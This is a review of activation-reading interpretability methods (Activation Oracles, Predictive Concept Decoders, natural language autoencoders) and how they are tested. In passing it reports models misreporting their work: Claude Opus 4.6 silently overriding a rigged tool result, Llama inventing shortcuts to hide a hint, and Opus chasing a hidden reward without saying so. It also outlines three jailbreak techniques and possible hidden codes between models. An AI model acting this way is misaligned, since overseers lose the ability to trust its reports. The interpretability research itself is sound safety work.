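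This is the cleanest test for text inversion, but it can underrate the oracle, because if the model never detected the gap, its activations would contain nothing about it. The sycophancy result may also be too pessimistic. Other researchers later found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But ranking replies by its probability of answering "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so its bias toward "No" had hidden information about sycophancy.

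In the study's largest experiment, the oracle had to explain why a reasoning model backtracked, meaning that it stopped and changed its approach, often after writing "Wait". The oracle was given activations from only a few tokens around that point. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300.

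To check whether even those answers depended on the model's state, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but left the tokens whose activations the oracle read unchanged. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit, and the oracle's explanation correctly changed from algebraic identities to the units digit. But "units digit" also appeared immediately before the tokens the oracle read. In the 15 edited examples, every time the oracle updated its explanation correctly, the new reason had appeared immediately before those tokens. The oracle may have been picking up a word that the activation still carried from the previous few tokens.

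Oracles can also answer from their own knowledge. Chinese models such as Qwen3 often refuse to discuss subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests, or lie about them, even though they know the facts. The researchers hoped the oracle would read those facts from the model's activations. The oracle did produce them, but it was a copy of Qwen and already knew them. In some cases it revealed more without activations, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened its censorship. The researchers want every future evaluation to include a run without activations, an easy check that would have exposed this problem immediately.

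The oracles did better on tasks close to their training. They recovered neighbouring words better than a language model shown the same short piece of text. They also often chose the correct reason for backtracking from four options, though the researchers tried only 15 such questions. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected it before the model's writing had visibly changed.

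Together with the December results, this suggests that the released oracles are better at finding something fine-tuning has built into a model than at following the model's reasoning on a particular problem. A safety team may need to do both. The researchers thought the weaknesses probably came from the training data and methods rather than from "a fundamental ceiling". They suggested training oracles on models' reasoning instead of web text, and teaching the oracles to admit uncertainty.

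### The wording of the question

Anthropic had a similar problem with an oracle for a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that simple changes to a question's wording moved scores by about 10% in either direction. One such change was from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

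The second question also suggests its own answer. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted. They also found confabulations harder to recognise in an oracle's answers, because the oracle can build them around whatever the question mentions. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, their oracle invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable.

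Part of this problem is easy to fix for yes-or-no questions. Adding one word, as in "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?", can change a Qwen oracle's accuracy by 20 percentage points, because it makes the oracle more likely to say yes, or more likely to say no, to everything. Ranking the replies by how likely the oracle is to say "Yes", as AUROC does, largely removes the effect. Open-ended questions have no equivalent fix, but a researcher can ask the same question several times. In the guessing game, a single answer from one oracle was right 47% of the time. When researchers took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, they accepted a word in just 19% of cases, but 94% of those words were right. This would be useful to an auditor who needs a few reliable leads and can check them another way.

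### Three ways to start an oracle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared ways of preparing a model before training it to answer questions. Some of their oracles started as plain copies of Opus 4.6. Others were first trained on context prediction, using between 16,000 and 3 million passages. A third group started from natural language autoencoders, which are trained without labelled answers to describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it. All of the oracles were then trained on Pan and colleagues' questions.

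Every oracle that started from an autoencoder beat the plain copy. But training the autoencoder further did not reliably produce a better oracle, and context prediction often did about as well with much less computation. The researchers conclude that autoencoders are not yet the most practical starting point.

The comparison also shows that scaling up training data does not always help. On one test, oracles that had trained on 2 or 3 million passages tried to write out the preceding text instead of answering the question. They had learned that task, which has plentiful data and automatic scoring, so thoroughly that later training in answering questions could not override it. The training recipe was deliberately minimal and used one narrow set of questions, so adding more varied questions might prevent this.

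### Better training questions

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) focused on the training data. The researchers, whose advisers included Nanda and Adam Karvonen, suspected that Pan and colleagues' questions encouraged vague answers. Many were about details of a long prompt that the activations might not contain, so the oracle could only guess.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* instead proposes that training questions should be solvable and targeted. A question is solvable if the activations contain the answer, and the researchers pursued this by using text that the target model had written itself. A question is targeted if an oracle cannot answer it by text inversion. To write such questions, the researchers used another AI model to split the target's reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of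 the first part but possible to answer from its activations.

To measure the results, the researchers built AObench, a set of 11 evaluations. It covers vagueness, confabulation and several tasks from the earlier studies, including the guessing game, sycophancy and backtracking. One evaluation gives the oracle identical words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully, as in the swimming-pool experiment.

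The new oracles confabulated less and were noticeably less vague, but the researchers describe the gains as modest. They also found that giving the oracle activations from several layers at once lowered the training loss but did not substantially improve evaluation results, even though an activation from one layer leaves out whatever the model computes at other layers. In an earlier solo project, using six layers had raised accuracy on unfamiliar classification tasks by about 11 points. Those were simple tasks such as identifying a language, and the benefit may not extend to harder questions.

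The training loss was misleading in another way. Performance on context prediction improved steadily with more data, as an advocate of scale would hope, but most of the improvement on AObench came in the first tenth of training. The researchers warn that the oracle may only be learning surface patterns in text. Oracles trained for a single narrow task usually matched a linear probe but never clearly beat one. A group with one well-defined question and enough labelled examples therefore has little reason to train an oracle, which also takes far more compute to run. The oracle's advantage is that it can be given a new question without new labels.

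It is less clear how often an oracle beats reading the text. On backtracking, an oracle given activations from 20 tokens did about as well as Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 tokens it did better. In another early trial, a model trained on the same tasks with the text in place of the activations performed about as well as the oracle. The researchers were not confident enough in that trial to treat it as strong evidence. An oracle could still be useful for finding where a network stores some information.

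The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the oracle for answers that were specific, falsifiable and not obviously wrong. Some scores rose and others fell. The main obstacle was that the AI judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with written criteria, so the researchers advise anyone training an oracle to read the data and outputs themselves. Context prediction needs no judge and can use as much computation as a developer has. Training an oracle to answer the questions safety researchers care about still requires people to write good examples and recognise good answers, so cheaper computation alone will do less to improve those answers.

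## Predictive Concept Decoders: forcing answers through a readable list of concepts

Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoder, published in the same month as Activation Oracles, is meant to make a decoder's answers easier to trace by requiring it to answer from a short list of concepts. The list cannot hold everything in an activation, so the answers could be less accurate. Huang and colleagues tested whether more training data would reduce this loss of accuracy.

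### From activation to list to answer

The system has an encoder and a decoder, both trained to study one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token, the encoder reads the activation a at layer 15 and computes

z = TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

a′ = W_emb z

The matrix W_enc has 32,768 rows, one for each concept, and each row is a direction in activation space. Multiplying it by a and adding the constants b_enc gives every concept a strength. TopK keeps the k largest strengths, normally 16, and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is the list of concepts. W_emb then turns the list back into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the decoder can take as input in place of a word.

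The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of additional weights. It receives the vectors a′ followed by a question in plain English, and writes an answer without access to the original activations. The encoder produces its lists without access to the question, so its lists for the message about the trench and the trowel have to work for a question about the user's job as well as one about the user's age.

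Each token has its own list, so a 100-token message produces up to 1,600 entries. Many will be repeats, and a person checking an answer would probably look only at the strongest entries.

### Learning from web text

The first stage of training needs no questions. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens, a prefix, a middle and a suffix. Llama reads the prefix and the middle, and the encoder turns its activations on the middle into lists. The decoder then has to predict each suffix token sₜ from those lists and the suffix tokens before it. The loss is

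L = − Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, lists for the middle)

which is small when the decoder gives a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The encoder and decoder train together, so the encoder learns to list whatever helps the decoder predict.

The researchers say they aim to predict the model's behaviour, but the target at this stage is the web page's actual text, which may differ from what Llama would have written. They expected Llama's own predictions to be a better target, but the results were slightly worse, and the concepts stopped becoming more interpretable sooner. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, web text has another weakness, because a decoder that knows the earlier text can predict much of what comes next even if it learns little about the model's internal reasoning. However, training oracles on the target model's own writing brought only minor gains.

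Some concepts fall out of use during training. A concept that never reaches the top 16 has no effect on the decoder's predictions, so the main loss gives the encoder no reason to change it. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing for any token. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second loss. For each activation, they take the 500 unused concepts whose directions wᵢ match it best, counting a concept as unused if it has not appeared in the last million tokens, and add

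L_aux = −(ε / 500) Σᵢ wᵢ · a, with ε = 0.0001

Reducing this loss moves those directions slightly towards the activation, which makes them more likely to appear on the list for similar text. The loss kept over 90% of the concepts in use. Giving every direction the same length did not work as a remedy, and neither did starting with much longer lists that shrank to 16 concepts over the first tenth of training.

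### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

The encoder has almost the same form as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but an SAE is trained to make a′ as close as possible to a, by minimising ‖a − a′‖². In a Predictive Concept Decoder, a′ only has to help the decoder predict text and need not resemble a. Training for prediction seems to answer the Google DeepMind team's complaint that nobody could connect reconstruction error to a practical goal.

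Huang and colleagues measured the concepts' interpretability and coverage. For interpretability, they sampled 400 concepts and used software to describe each one from the passages that activated it most. A second model then used only the description to predict how strongly the concept would activate in new text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. For coverage, they took user attributes, such as being married or divorced, and checked how well the best single concept separated the two groups.

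With the second loss in place, both measures rose as the training data increased, then began to level off past 100 million tokens. The concepts did better than those of SAEs trained on the same text when there were fewer than 36 million tokens, but with more data, SAEs that kept 50 active concepts per token overtook them. Lengthening the decoder's list did not produce the same improvement in preliminary experiments.

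To find the cause, the researchers trained hybrid SAEs rewarded for preserving Llama's predictions instead of its activations. These levelled off in the same way, which suggests that the training signal is responsible. The researchers think predicting outputs may be too easy a goal, because once the list is good enough for that, training does little to make the encoder describe the rest of the activation.

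Meanwhile, the decoder's loss kept falling, so it kept getting better at predicting text after the concepts had almost stopped becoming easier for people to understand. This is awkward for anyone relying on scale. The loss rewards concepts only for being useful to the decoder, not for being readable to people. A better objective might change this result, as might a larger run, since the largest used only 144 million tokens on one fairly small model.

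### User attributes

For the second stage, Huang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder on Transluce's earlier questions about what a model believes about its user. They trained on 78 of the 80 attributes and kept gender and age for testing. Half of the training examples were still web text, to stop the decoder from forgetting what it had learned.

Predictive Concept Decoders compared its decoder with a LatentQA decoder, which has the same design but reads the whole activation without a list of concepts in between. With little pretraining, the Predictive Concept Decoder did much worse. From 36 million tokens onwards, the two were about equal, so the list barely reduced performance on this task. A decoder that had to use the concepts of the best SAE did poorly, even after training with them. People found the SAE's concepts at least as interpretable as the Predictive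 Concept Decoder's, so a decoder can't necessarily use concepts just because people can interpret them.

Some of these test questions make text inversion harder. In one example, the system prompt states that the user is a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives activations only from the user's message, which does not mention gender, so a correct answer needs information that Llama carried forward from the system prompt. The description of one relevant concept mentioned "gender" and "girl", which is much more helpful than the "Jeff" and "Luis" behind a similar answer about a man.

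### Jailbreaks and secret hints

The researchers next tested the decoder on behaviour it was not trained to explain. They took 50 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, and put each into three known jailbreaks. "Distractors" places the request among innocent tasks, "Dream" makes it the title of a lesson in a student's dream, and "3 Words" splits it into separate words for a storytelling game. They kept the prompts that got a harmful answer from Llama within ten attempts.

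The decoder received activations from the prompt, without Llama's reply, and a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" Another AI model judged whether the answer named the harmful act. The researchers compared the decoder with LatentQA and with asking Llama itself, either as a participant in the conversation or as an outside reader of the transcript. The question's wording affected every method, so they tried three versions and kept each method's best result on each jailbreak.

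On "Dream", the decoder with 16 concepts per token named the act 50% of the time, while all the other methods stayed below 30%. On "3 Words", removing the list at test time more than tripled the score, even though the decoder had never trained on raw activations. With the list, the decoder began to succeed only at around 72 million tokens of pretraining. Allowing 32 concepts instead of 16 at test time also helped, but 64 could make the results worse.

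These scores may overstate how well the decoder reads Llama's state. The "Dream" prompt contains the harmful request word for word, so the decoder could name that request through text inversion alone. Every prompt in the test had produced a successful jailbreak. Testing whether the decoder can predict that Llama will comply would require asking the same questions about prompts that Llama refused.

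The test of secret hints used homework questions about the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers. Llama could not answer these unaided, but it could when the user included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told it to pretend it had worked the answer out. When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent one, such as a clever combination of algorithms.

Both learned decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. The Predictive Concept Decoder with its list removed did best, and LatentQA was a close second. The version with 16 concepts had some success, but again only after 72 million tokens. Several of its answers repeated the phrase "top-secret shortcut" from the user's message. Anyone who could read that message would have found the hint, so these results are better evidence that Llama's account of itself was unreliable than that the decoder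 found something hidden.

On both "3 Words" and the hints, the decoder did best without a list for people to inspect. But training with the list still seems to have helped. Without the list, the decoder has the same architecture as LatentQA, and both were trained on the same data, yet the decoder did substantially better on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the list forced it to attend to more specific concepts during training. Sutton would expect a restriction added for people's benefit to eventually hold a system back, but at this scale it sometimes helped.

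### Implanted concepts

In the most convincing test, Huang and colleagues used Jack Lindsey's list of 58 concepts, which includes dogs, denim and volcanoes. Lindsey had previously added concepts to Claude Opus 4's activations and asked whether it detected anything, and it succeeded about 20% of the time. For each concept on the list, Huang and colleagues made a steering vector from two short passages, only one of which hinted at the concept. They added the vector to Llama's activations on the message "Hi.", which has almost no content, and then asked the decoder, "Is the assistant thinking about any specific concepts?"

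Recovering the word "Hi" does not help on this test. The Predictive Concept Decoder named the implanted concept much more often than either LatentQA or Llama itself, although it had never been trained on steered activations. As pretraining continued, the version with 16 concepts caught up with the version that had no list. The decoder's answers were uneven. For "trees" it described plant roots, but for "dog" it described a virtual assistant. The test does not show how well the decoder would find a conclusion that Llama had reached by itself, which may be a weaker signal than a vector added on purpose.

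The researchers also compared the 16 concepts that best matched each implanted vector in the encoder's dictionary with the 16 best matches in an SAE's. Both sets reliably included something related, but the SAE's had more concepts that were directly relevant. One of the encoder's matches for "bags" was a concept for purses and handbags, but one of its matches for "betrayal" was a concept for the words "functionality" and "features". The researchers acknowledge that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying activations. A person exploring a model without a specific question could therefore do better with an SAE, even though the decoder needs its own concepts to answer well.

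### What the bottleneck guarantees

For a fixed question, the activation a can affect the answer y only through the list z. In the notation of information theory, where I(a; y) measures how much y reveals about a,

I(a; y) ≤ I(a; z)

This holds however large or capable the decoder is. But the decoder can still add things from its own knowledge, so an answer can include a confabulation or an inference that Llama never made.

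The list can also carry far more information than is needed to identify a single token. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits, while identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes about 17. In principle, the list for one token could encode 11 tokens of text, not counting the information in the strengths. A trained encoder will not use this capacity perfectly, but the bottleneck is clearly too wide to rule out text inversion.

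Another problem is that people rely on the concepts' labels, which the decoder doesn't read. Software wrote the labels after training, based on passages that activated each concept, but the decoder has learned its own way to use each concept and its strength. If a concept labelled "outdoor work" is usually a little stronger for archaeologists than for builders, the decoder could learn to identify archaeologists from the strength. A person would see only "outdoor work" and not know where the answer came from.

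Researchers know this problem as leakage from earlier work on concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts first and then use them to choose a final label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes one form, in which a concept's predicted value Ĉᵢ reveals more about the label Y than its true value Cᵢ does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

A model can therefore predict its concepts accurately and still pass extra information through them. This leakage also makes it harder to control a model by correcting its concepts, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that making each concept a yes or no and training the concepts separately from the final task prevents leakage. Models are more prone to leakage when they pass on continuous values and their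 training does little to enforce the concepts' intended meanings. Transluce's encoder passes on continuous strengths, and its concepts had no intended meanings for training to enforce.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage that predicts the task label using only the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If the prediction is more accurate than it would be with the concepts' true values, the concepts are leaking information. A similar test for Transluce's system would remove every concept whose label concerns gender and check whether the decoder could still identify the user's gender. Huang and colleagues compared the decoder's answers with the concept labels, but they did not remove or exchange individual concepts to see whether the answers changed.

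Better labels would solve part of the problem. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues found in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations* that a language model could describe such concepts reliably after they trained an adapter with only one more parameter than an activation has dimensions. Such descriptions could correct wrong labels, but even a correct label would not show what the decoder infers from a concept's strength.

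A list can also show what a decoder leaves out. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently failed to name a concept, even though it was still detectable inside them. With a Predictive Concept Decoder, a person could see that the concept was on the list but missing from the answer, though only if the encoder had included it.

### Checking two surprising answers

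Huang and colleagues used the lists to check two claims they had not expected. One was the decoder's explanation, given about half the time, that Llama refused harmful requests out of concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. The researchers count this as independent evidence because the labels and the answers came from different procedures.

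This is weak evidence about Llama's reasons. The same label also lists full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on a wide range of text. The paper does not report how often the concept appears for harmless requests. Requests for help with crimes would also activate legal concepts whether or not those concepts caused the refusal. The question itself, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?", offers only two answers, one of which is self-interest.

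The other claim has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. As a date, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Earlier work at Transluce had found neurons related to dates behind this mistake, and suppressing them corrected it. That intervention is a mechanistic check, and a much better reason to believe the decoder than the agreement between its answer and the labels.

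### Independent tests and safety cases

Most independent tests in 2026 examined other learned decoders. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that popular methods could succeed on earlier benchmarks without access to the target model's internals. The jailbreak and hint experiments need a control that also lacks this access. Asking Llama to read the transcript is only a partial control, because Llama was not trained to answer such questions and sometimes refused or obeyed the jailbreak. A fairer comparison would give a copy of Llama the same training as the decoder but have it read the prompt as text.

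These controls matter more if developers start relying on the lists. One commenter on *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* thought concept bottlenecks were very promising for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The commenter's reasons were much the same as those for relying on a chain of thought, but they thought a bottleneck might scale better and be less affected by a model's awareness of its situation. Asked which tasks such a case should include, the commenter suggested stress tests with prompts unlike those in training. For a Predictive Concept Decoder, these tests would need to check the labels as well as the answers.

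### From lists to formulas

An unordered list also leaves out how its concepts are related. The decoder gets a list for every token, so it may be able to infer the relations from the order of the lists, but a person reading a single list could not.

The formulas that *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes would state them. If a user writes, "My sister is an archaeologist and I'm an accountant," the output might be

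job(sister, archaeologist) ∧ job(user, accountant)

where ∧ means "and". Huang and colleagues also suggest replacing the single linear layer with a transformer that combines information from several tokens, and reading several of Llama's layers at once. They would judge these changes by whether they help people understand the model, and they give no method for training an encoder to write formulas. A formula would not prevent leakage either, since the decoder could learn a meaning for "job" that differs from the obvious one.

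Two of the decoder's developers have since worked with Arora, Wu and colleagues on a system that automatically describes attribution graphs, a form of explanation that already includes relations (*ADAG*, April 2026).

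## Natural Language Autoencoders: learned descriptions tested by other methods

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes an activation and writes a short description of it. Researchers have to suspect something before they can ask an Activation Oracle or a Predictive Concept Decoder about it, but an NLA needs no question, so its description may mention something nobody had thought to ask about. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, after using it in safety audits of its Claude models. Its researchers treated the descriptions as leads and tested the important ones by other methods. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

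### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original activation's information.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a few short snippets about a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token in that prompt. The verbalizer does not receive the conversation that produced the activation. The reconstructor has only the model's layers up to the one under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through. It takes the description as input, and a final learned step converts its last activation into the reconstruction.

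For an activation h and a description z, training minimises the average squared error

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable.

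Plain copies of the target wrote nonsense at first, because they had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 had read the passages but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations might encode.

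The main stage of training does not require summaries. Gradients cannot pass through written words from the reconstructor to the verbalizer, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with reward −‖h − AR(z)‖². In the open-model versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

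This stage raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps:

FVE ≈ a + b log(steps)

For example, if going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds 0.03, the next 0.03 takes another 2,000 steps, and the 0.03 after that takes another 4,000. The method still fits Sutton's argument better than most interpretability tools do, because any text supplies more activations, scoring is automatic, and the score keeps rising with computation.

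NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. The Activation Oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B needed less than a sixth as many chip-hours, though on a newer chip. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

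### A tool result that Claude ignored

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

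The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that answer when replying. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

They then tested this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem. Both its own answer and the tool's result influenced the reply, but its own answer influenced it more. The graph therefore supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it does not test the conclusion about deception, which depends on where a few words appeared in the descriptions.

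Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this as a general workflow, in which an NLA quickly provides a hypothesis and a slower method tests it. Their case studies are selected successes, so they do not show how often an NLA's hypotheses fail these tests.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, Opus replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word hadn't triggered the reply. Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

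They counted the languages named in the descriptions of five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The language Opus eventually used appeared in the descriptions well before its reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not naming languages at random.

Opus seemed to persistently treat the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Training on these would teach a model to look for faint clues to the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found matching examples. Retraining the model without them would test the cause more directly, but the researchers had already found a fault that Anthropic could correct.

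### Editing a description

Because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, researchers can also edit a description and test what the edit does to the model. They reconstruct both versions and use the difference as a steering vector:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions suggested that, by the end of that line, Opus 4.6 already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, then used the edits to steer the model at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy or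 broke off into comments.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. An experiment on rewards avoids this problem. The system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

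A random vector may also be too weak a control. Independent researchers used edited descriptions to correct Gemma's mistakes on maths problems. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, and its NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. After the researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two, Gemma gave the correct answer, 6.

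This is weaker support for the description than it appears. When the researchers tried the method on 65 problems that seemed suitable for it, a problem's own edit corrected 11 mistakes, and an edit from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to change the answer, whatever the description contained. The test therefore needs to compare each edit with edits made for other texts.

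### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs regularly describe things that are not there. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Researchers can catch such confabulations by checking the original text, but they cannot check claims about the model's thoughts that way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the NLA's descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more accurate than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject correctly but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and place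 little weight on any single detail.

They hoped the reconstructor might help separate true claims from false ones. For each claim c, they deleted it from the description and measured the increase in error:

‖h − AR(z without c)‖² − ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims also helped reconstruction if they were related to the text. For example, the reconstructor can still infer from the name of the wrong Korean king that the passage concerns Korean history.

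The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people cannot read. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. If the information had been in the exact wording or order, FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only a little, and the drop did not grow with training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but shortening also removed ordinary content.

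These NLAs therefore showed little sign of a hidden code. The score alone would not prevent one, because some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while FVE rose. Even with the warm start, writing quality declined steadily during training.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. A nickname can likewise identify a person while conveying little about them. On this view, NLAs raise the same problem as chains of thought, in that people may take text trained to accompany a process as an accurate report of it.

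Chalnev's results fit this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations, so the descriptions had lost or obscured properties that a simple tool could find. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates the score under the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer from the score under an independent reconstructor, which would not have learned the verbalizer's habits. It also assesses each claim separately.

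A description can also identify an activation by reproducing the text it came from, which is called text inversion. An NLA cannot copy a passage longer than its description, but it sometimes quotes parts of one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a variant for Qwen3-8B that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. The variant reached an FVE of about 0.8, while a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached 0.64.

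Copying the last few words was therefore enough to get most of that score. The extra copying did not seem to hurt the variant's performance on the researchers' other tests, but it makes a high FVE less impressive.

### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction does not reward accuracy, an NLA's accuracy may depend on the guesses in its warm start. Independent researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and varied only the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start.

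The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations, probably because a sentence that never changes wastes space in a description of limited length. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its guesses to make it harder to remove. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. Reinforcement learning can evidently remove some of the irrelevant material that the verbalizer learns during the warm start.

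In the main experiment, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. Another version of Claude later split the NLA's descriptions into claims and scored how many were true of the text.

| Measure | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
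| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score (FVE), although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. A developer looking only at FVE would have had no reason to suspect that more than 99% of one NLA's claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate, whereas Anthropic found that accuracy stayed flat.

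The researchers offer two possible explanations. First, a little accurate information may be enough for reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly even when it made up the rest, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to use.

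Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and larger NLAs may behave differently. The researchers put the accuracy of Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 at 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That NLA was much more accurate than theirs, even though it reconstructed activations less well, with an FVE of only 0.61. In both cases, something other than the reconstruction score determined how far people could trust the text.

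### What longer training improves

The public can try NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced this in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, where they also warned users about confabulation and asked researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

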